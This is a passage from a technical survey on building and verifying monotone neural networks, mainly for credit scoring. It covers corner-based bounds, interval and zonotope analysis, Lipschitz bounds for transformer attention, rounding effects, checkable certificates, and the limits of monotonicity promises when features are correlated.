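For ω = (−1, 0, −2, 0.5), the coefficients are −1, 0, 0.14 and 1.78. Each increase is an exponential, which is always positive, so the coefficients rise whatever values ω takes in training. MKAN also makes the weights on the curves positive and adds a ReLU term. The curves can bend either way, so the score can taper off. An earlier design, MonoKAN, has to correct its parameters during training to keep them in the permitted range.

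The table compares these designs with the networks that were alternately trained and checked with an integer program until they passed. For smooth min-max networks, it shows the best variant on each data set. These networks date from 2024 and are based on ones that Sill built from minima and maxima in 1997.

| Approach | COMPAS | Loan Defaulter | Chest X-Ray | Blog Feedback (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
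| Train and check | 68.8% | 65.2% | 66.3% | 0.158 |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | – | 0.156 |
| Smooth min-max | 69.5% | 65.5% | 70.1% | 0.154 |
| MKAN | 69.6% | 65.5% | 68.7% | 0.154 |

Training and checking did better than lattice networks in 2020, but these newer designs have since done better still. The gains are below one percentage point except on the chest X-rays, and Krasnov and colleagues warn against reading MKAN's small reported spread as a tight confidence interval. Still, nothing in the table suggests that building monotonicity in reduces accuracy more than enforcing it through a check.

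Building monotonicity in can improve accuracy when the true relationship is monotone. On randomly generated increasing polynomials in six variables, an unrestricted Kolmogorov-Arnold network had a median squared error of 16,063 on test data, compared with 0.05 for the monotone version, MKAN. However, an MKAN as defined increases in every input. Credit models usually need the option of monotonicity in only selected features, which Krasnov and colleagues leave to future work.

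### Two corners instead of a set analysis

Monotonicity also makes it easier to verify other properties of the output. Over a box, an increasing function is smallest at the corner where every input is smallest, and largest at the opposite corner. Take a made-up score that depends on income i and education e:

y = ReLU(2i + e − 1) + 2·min(i + e, 1),

with i between 0.2 and 0.6 and e between 0.5 and 1.

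| Quantity | Lower corner (0.2, 0.5) | Upper corner (0.6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2i + e − 1) | 0 | 1.2 |
| min(i + e, 1) | 0.7 | 1 |
| y | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Every applicant in the box scores between 1.4 and 3.2, and both limits are exact. A box with 20 features has about a million corners, but two evaluations are still enough to find both limits. If the score falls with debt, the lowest score occurs at the highest debt. If some features have no required direction, the verifier can fix the monotone ones at the appropriate ends of their ranges and analyse only the others as a set.

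The corners also show that the score changes by at most 1.8 across the box, but they don't limit its slope, because an increasing score can rise almost vertically. A bank that also wants a sensitivity cap can bound the derivative separately or use a design that controls both. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* lists one such design, by Kitouni and colleagues (2023). It trains a network whose slopes stay between −λ and λ, then adds λ times each monotone feature to its output, so the slopes for those features lie between 0 and 2λ.

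Corner checks can also replace much larger searches. Alavi and colleagues use them to prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state. Their barrier function B is low at the starting states and high at the unsafe ones, and the proof must show that the system never leaves the states with B ≤ δ. Both B and the next state f(x) increase with the state x. Each cell of states has a lower corner a and an upper corner b. If B(a) > δ, then B exceeds δ throughout the cell, and the cell needs no further check. Otherwise it is enough to check that B(f(b)) ≤ δ, because every state in the cell moves to a state no larger than f(b).

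*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) extends corner checks to systems that consist of monotone parts but are not monotone as a whole. The proof assumes that the simulated system is monotone and that every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe. If the number of cells stays fixed, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. For a network of 13,659 oscillators, the check took 13 minutes and 13,666 simulator runs, while one competing method did not converge within 12 hours and another ran out of memory.

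### Why intervals lose nothing on monotone programs

*Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis* (Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2024) explains the corner rule in terms of abstract interpretation. Suppose a program computes |x| and its only possible inputs are −7 and 7, so the output is always 7. Interval analysis replaces the two inputs with [−7, 7] and returns [0, 7], so it falsely warns that dividing by the output could mean dividing by zero. If the program is monotone, the added inputs don't widen the output interval, because their outputs lie between those of the smallest and largest actual inputs.

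Campion and colleagues prove that every monotone program has an interval analysis that returns its exact smallest and largest outputs, provided the program terminates and the set of inputs has a least and a greatest element. The bounds from the usual interval rules can be looser. For example, 2x − x is increasing, but for x in [0, 1] the rules return [−1, 2], while evaluating it at 0 and 1 gives the exact range [0, 1]. If all weights are non-negative, the usual rules are exact because every lower limit comes from the lower corner of the input box and every upper limit from the upper corner.

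The theorem's guarantee of exactness fails for zones, a more detailed domain that also bounds the differences between variables. When the analysis adds an input, an increasing program can move it so that these differences change, even though the range of each variable stays the same.

The paper also gives rules for proving monotonicity from a program's text. An assignment passes if the partial derivatives of its expression are non-negative over a convex region. For a conditional such as the one in ReLU, both branches must be non-decreasing, and at the boundary the branch for smaller inputs must not return more than the branch for larger ones. This rule accepts a step from 0 to 1 and rejects one from 1 to 0, although both have slope 0 on either side of the jump. Loops need a separate rule because repeating an increasing operation can still break monotonicity. For example, adding 2 until x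 is at least 3 turns 0 into 4 but 1 into 3.

These rules are sound but incomplete, and many monotone networks fail them. An integer program can prove that the earlier toy score, 2·ReLU(e − d) − ReLU(e − d − 0.5), never falls as education rises, but the assignment rule fails because the last step subtracts a neuron. In practice, the rules work much better for networks with non-negative weights than for ordinarily trained networks.

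### Building a network from two monotone parts

Most functions a network has to learn both rise and fall, but a smooth function on a box can always be written as one increasing function minus another. Krasnov and colleagues use this to estimate how much larger a monotone network must be when it only has to sort data into groups. If an ordinary network does this with N features, k of which are not monotone, then some increasing network can do it with N + k, because two increasing features can replace each non-monotone one. The theorem assumes ball-shaped groups and does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

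Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build the subtraction into the network itself. They train two networks with non-negative weights, Φ₊ and Φ₋, and output Φ = Φ₊ − Φ₋. For a box with lower corner a and upper corner b, the output lies in

[Φ₊(a) − Φ₋(b), Φ₊(b) − Φ₋(a)].

Evaluating both parts at both corners is therefore enough to enclose the output, even though Φ itself is not monotone.

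How tight this range is depends on the choice of the two parts. The function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2:

| Φ₊ | Φ₋ | Computed range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2·max(x − 1, 0) | [−2, 2] | 4 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | [−1, 1] | 2 |

The true range has width 1, but no pair of increasing functions can give a width below 2. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the smallest width such a pair can give equals the function's total variation, which adds up all its rises and falls. For several inputs, this width is the largest such total along any path on which no input decreases.

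To find good parts, training minimizes the prediction error plus a weight β times the width of the range around each training example. This takes three evaluations per example, one for the prediction error and two for the range. Similar training methods must send a whole set of inputs through the network at every step.

They tested the method on two artificial functions and on models of a pendulum and a system of tanks. R² (1 for a perfect fit) was at most 0.011 lower than for unrestricted networks. The next table shows results for eight-layer networks trained on a one-input function. A relative width of 1 means that the computed range is as narrow as the range found by sampling.

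| Method | Relative width | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Corner evaluation | 1.05 | 1 |
| Intervals | 1.05 | 11 |
| Zonotopes | 1.44 | 32 |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 1.26 | 256 |
| Linear bounds with optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | 1.002 | 20,600 |

With non-negative weights, intervals always give the same range as the corners, so the advantages of using corners are speed and a width that takes little computation to reduce during training. With 100 inputs, the relative width was 1.17 for corners and 360 for zonotopes. In two-layer networks, zonotopes were narrower, at 1.08 compared with 5.92 for corners.

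For the tanks, a β of 0.01 reduced the relative width from 1.88 to 1.00 and hardly changed R². Raising β to 1 lowered R² to 0.86, because the ranges were already tight and training could shrink them further only by flattening the function. A function of one input can have a relative width of 1 only if it doesn't turn around within the interval, so the tightest results for the one-input function don't show how the method performs where the function both rises and falls. All the tests were regression tasks.

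A mixed-monotone network can still fall as education rises. To rule this out, a designer can leave education out of Φ₋. This costs little expressive power. If a score f rises with education and its slope in debt d is never below −C, we can write

f = (f + C·d) − C·d.

The first part increases in both features, and the second doesn't involve education.

### Choosing between a design and a check

Building monotonicity in is better when the bank knows the requirement before training and the requirement applies to every applicant. The guarantee then covers the whole input space, including applicants unlike any in the data. A monotone design also saves work if the bank plans to verify many output properties later, because each check can use the corners of the input region.

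The bank still has to make the right quantity monotone. If the network has separate logits for "approve" and "refuse", building the approval logit to rise is not enough. The designer should also build the refusal logit to fall, or use a single score.

For a model already in use, checking is the better first step. Replacing the network with a monotone design requires retraining, which can change every applicant's score, and the bank must then validate the new model. If the check proves that the existing network is monotone, the bank can keep it. An inconclusive result alone does not justify replacing it. If the check finds a real violation, the bank can retrain the network until a solver verifies that it is monotone, correct its scores with a monotone envelope, or switch to a monotone design.

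A requirement that covers only part of the input space also favours checking afterwards. Suppose an insurer's risk predictions should be 0.3 at age 20, 0.1 at 50 and 0.3 at 80, and must not fall with age after 60. A network whose output never decreases with age must be wrong by at least 0.1 at 20 or 50. The insurer can instead train an ordinary network and verify it only on ages above 60. A designer can still build in a simple threshold like this one by replacing age with two inputs, min(age, 60), which is unconstrained, and max(age − 60, 0), for which the output must not decrease. This becomes harder if the requirement depends on several features at once, such as age and existing illnesses.

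When a requirement comes up late in development, the time and compute needed for retraining matter most. A small tabular network may take minutes to retrain, so a monotone design can be quicker than a long search for a proof. If retraining is slow or needs a lot of compute, or the network has already passed other tests, the bank should first search for violations and then try to prove the property. It should do the same for late requirements such as a sensitivity cap or a ranking of two features, because a design that only fixes the sign of a slope guarantees neither.

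## How far do these checks scale, and what weakens the guarantee?

A derivative check can be inconclusive because it runs out of time or memory, or because its bounds are too wide. Singh and colleagues list both problems among the limits of abstract interpretation on large models. Running the same analysis with a faster program or a larger graphics card helps with timeouts but doesn't tighten the bounds. For example, computing linear bounds for a six-layer CIFAR10 network took only about 30 seconds, but the resulting Lipschitz bound was above a million.

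### What sets the cost

The derivative program has roughly two to five times as many operations as the network, according to Singh and colleagues. Reverse mode bounds all the slopes of a credit score in one pass, but the analysis must keep in memory the shapes it computed for the network until that pass reaches them.

The choice of abstract domain can matter even more. The table shows how many multiplications are needed to bound the hidden values of a network with only a few inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, all undecided. It ignores constant factors, such as the need for both a lower and an upper limit. Bounding the derivatives takes additional multiplications.

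| Domain | What it tracks | Multiplications | Where it loses precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two limits per quantity | 90,000 | Wherever quantities depend on the same input, even in sums |
| Zonotopes | A centre and one coefficient per noise symbol | 45 million | At undecided ReLUs and at products of varying quantities |
| Linear bounds | Two linear functions per quantity | 45 million | At the same operations, because it encloses each one separately |

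An interval pass uses each weight once for the lower bound and once for the upper. A zonotope analysis replaces every undecided ReLU with a linear approximation and adds a new noise symbol to cover the error, so each quantity entering the last hidden layer has more than 900 coefficients. Linear bounds take little storage per neuron, but bounding one neuron requires working back through all the earlier layers. Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the number of operations by four for intervals and by eight for the other two domains. Run times also depend on the implementation. On the much smaller Adult network, Pasado took about 500 times as long as intervals.

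A more expensive domain does not always give a tighter bound. One example from Singh and colleagues comes down to whether

1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

stays positive for x₁ in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.7]. Applied to this expression, intervals and linear bounds both give the exact minimum, 0.2. The zonotope gives just under 0.12, because its enclosure of the undecided second ReLU includes negative values, which a ReLU never returns. Pasado therefore keeps an interval alongside each zonotope and uses it to tighten the result.

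### How slack multiplies with depth

The Lipschitz bound that takes the least compute is the product of the layers' constants. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe this bound as typically far too pessimistic. It can be loose even if every layer's constant is exact. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next layer halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound is 4. But the two layers together return the original input, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a bound of 4¹⁰, or about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

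An analysis that tracks each entry of the Jacobian avoids this particular error, but other errors grow in the same way. Suppose a slope truly lies between 0.5 and 1, and every layer makes the computed interval 20% wider around its centre:

| Layers | Computed range of the slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | [0.45, 1.05] |
| 6 | [0.004, 1.50] |
| 7 | [−0.15, 1.65] |
| 20 | [−8.8, 10.3] |

The monotonicity proof succeeds with six layers and fails with seven, even though the upper bound on the slope rises by only a tenth. A sensitivity bound gradually becomes less useful as a network gets deeper, but a monotonicity proof fails as soon as the lower bound on the slope falls below 0.

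### Why attention is the hard case

Transformers, the networks behind language models, process sequences of vectors called tokens. Each layer contains a set of attention heads. A head computes a query vector for one token, and a key vector and a value vector for every token. It scores each key by its dot product with the query. The softmax turns these scores into weights, and the head returns the weighted average of the value vectors.

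Even a tiny attention head has no global Lipschitz constant. Let the tokens be three numbers, x, c and −c, and let each token serve as its own query, key and value. The output for the first token is

y = (x·exp(x²) + c·exp(cx) − c·exp(−cx)) / (exp(x²) + exp(cx) + exp(−cx)).

At x = 0 the three weights are equal, and the slope of y in x is (1 + 2c²)/3. This is about 6.3 for c = 3 and 600 for c = 30, and it grows without bound as c increases. The slope grows roughly as c² because c determines both how fast the weights shift and how far apart the values are.

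*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives softmax a constant of 1/2, so softmax alone does not explain why attention has no global constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* attributes this to unbounded sequence length, but that cannot be the cause in the example above, which always has three tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points instead to the magnitude of the inputs, and reports that attention has a finite constant if all inputs lie in a ball of fixed radius. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), the bound grows with both input magnitude and sequence length.

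A local proof therefore needs a bound on the size of the token vectors at every attention layer. GPT-2 provides one by applying layer normalization before each attention layer, which keeps the length of each vector below a fixed value. But layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of the vector's entries, so its slope is steep when those entries are almost equal.

Designers can also replace the dot product. One alternative, L₂ attention, has a Lipschitz bound that does not depend on the magnitude of the inputs. The bound still grows as √n·log n with sequence length n, so going from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies it by 20. LipsFormer changes the attention scores, the normalisation and the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These designs suit new models, since an existing transformer would need retraining.

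*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies how hard it is to bound the output of one standard attention head. If the query and the other tokens can all vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from multiplying two varying quantities, the query and the key. Derivative programs also multiply varying quantities at almost every step.

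Ataei's method bounds these products jointly instead of one operation at a time. Its error shrinks with the square of the input region's radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter but only roughly halves the output's range. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than those from linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each result bounds the output of a single head, not its derivatives.

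*BlockCert* (2025) certifies local Lipschitz bounds for some of the MLP sublayers, the parts without attention, in a larger language model, TinyLlama. Its bound for the whole model assumes that the blocks are Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues report that no transformer has a robustness certificate at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The computation graphs that Li and colleagues describe can represent transformers, so software support is less of an obstacle than getting a bound tight enough to use.

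### Faster programs for the same bounds

In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) speed up existing analyses without changing their bounds. Besides doing arithmetic, an analysis has to work out which coefficients can be non-zero and how to store them, which depends mostly on the architecture. For example, if two consecutive convolutions each read three neighbouring values, a bound on one output involves five neighbouring inputs, whatever the weights are.

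The Scepter system does the bookkeeping once and generates a program for the remaining arithmetic. The same program works for other weights and input regions, so a bank could reuse it after retraining its network.

On a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, Scepter completed DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation, on an image network with 13.6 million neurons. The existing DeepPoly programs in the comparison handled at most 968,000. Scepter's zonotope analysis handled up to 558,000 neurons. On networks that both could handle, Scepter's DeepPoly was 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the bound propagation library in alpha-beta-CROWN.

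All eight analyses in the evaluation bound neuron values rather than derivatives. A derivative graph also has a fixed structure for a given architecture, so the same idea may work for derivatives. A 5.7-fold speedup would then roughly offset the extra operations, but the experiments do not test this.

Speed can improve precision by allowing more splitting. On 80 stability properties of a quadrotor controller, with 25 seconds for each, the same splitting procedure settled all 80 with Scepter and 12 with auto_LiRPA. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million boxes per second. Even at that rate, processing all the boxes produced by cutting each of 20 features into four pieces would take two days.

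### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, while a computer rounds after almost every operation. Suppose a network computes a score as 3x − 2x on a machine that keeps three significant digits. The score equals x, so a verifier correctly proves that its slope is 1. But the machine gets this:

| x | 3x, rounded | 2x, rounded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
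| 3.33 | 9.99 | 6.66 | 3.33 |
| 3.34 | 10.0 | 6.68 | 3.32 |

Rounding can make the computed score fall when the input rises. These drops are usually tiny in the common 32-bit number format, which has about seven significant digits, but they can be larger in the 16-bit formats that make large networks faster, which have only two or three. Rounding also depends on the order of additions. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Two machines that add in different orders can therefore compute slightly different scores from the same weights.

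A positive lower bound on the slope leaves some room for rounding. If the slope is at least m, and rounding changes any score by at most δ, then raising the feature by t raises the computed score whenever

m·t > 2δ.

For m = 0.14 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this covers every increase above 0.000015, which includes any realistic difference in education. If the proof shows only that the slope is at least 0, there is no such margin.

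Rounding is less likely to break monotonicity in networks with non-negative weights. Rounding to the nearest representable number never reverses the order of two values, so an increasing network of this kind stays non-decreasing after rounding, as long as the machine always adds in the same order and its activation routine is non-decreasing.

The verifier also rounds, so it may report a lower limit of 10⁻⁹ when exact arithmetic would give a negative number. Rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up prevents this. One version of DeepJ accounts for rounding errors, and Ataei adds an explicit rounding allowance to the certificates for attention heads, but the proof that Scepter preserves an analysis's bounds assumes exact arithmetic. Even a verifier that rounds safely bounds only the network in exact arithmetic, unless it also models the rounding in the deployed network.

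### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program, and a mistake in it can produce a false proof. Suppose a programmer bounds the slope of tanh on [−1, 1] by computing the slope only at the endpoints. Both values are 0.42, so the tool reports a slope of 0.42 across the whole interval, although the slope at 0 is 1. It would wrongly accept a sensitivity cap of 0.5. Sampling a few slopes inside the interval would expose this bug, but such tests can miss rarer errors.

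Anyone can check a counterexample by rerunning the network. To make a proof checkable too, the verifier can output a certificate for a smaller, separate program to inspect. For example, suppose the claim is that 2x − y never exceeds 2 when x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0. Twice the inequality x ≤ 1 plus once the inequality −y ≤ 0 gives 2x − y ≤ 2, so the multipliers 2 and 1 are a complete certificate. The checker only has to confirm that the multipliers are non-negative and that the sum is correct, which it can do in exact fractions. A bug in the verifier's search therefore cannot make the checker accept a false claim. Ataei's bounds use the same principle, known in optimisation theory as weak duality.

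If the verifier split the input region, the checker must also confirm that the pieces cover all of it. For a derivative property, it must confirm that the derivative program computes the network's derivatives, because even a correct proof about the wrong program would not establish anything about the score.

Unproven assumptions also weaken a guarantee, even when the proof has been checked. *BlockCert* uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm its theorem about how errors combine across blocks. But some of the error bounds used in the theorem were measured on recorded inputs, so the resulting figure for the whole model is not guaranteed to hold for every input.

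### Changes that no real person could make

A correct proof can still cover inputs that cannot occur. In the Adult study, about 47% of the volume of the box with radius 0.4 describes impossible people, because its ranges for capital gains and losses include negative amounts. This is easy to fix here because the region is still a box if the analyst starts both ranges at 0.

Relationships between features are harder to handle. Monotonicity in education concerns applicants who are identical in everything else, including age and work experience. But someone who studies for another year usually has a year less work experience at the same age. Suppose the score is 0.3 times years of education plus 0.4 times years of work. The score rises with both, but swapping a year of work for a year of study lowers it by 0.1. So even if the bank has proved that its model is monotonic in education, it may be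 wrong to tell an applicant that she would have scored higher if she had stayed in education.

If the bank wants to make that promise, it should verify the combined change. Raising education by t while lowering experience by t changes the score at the rate

∂f/∂education − ∂f/∂experience,

which a verifier can bound like any other difference of derivatives. For the score above, this rate is −0.1, so the check refutes the promise. The bank still has to decide which features change together and by how much, and a verifier cannot confirm that choice from the network alone.
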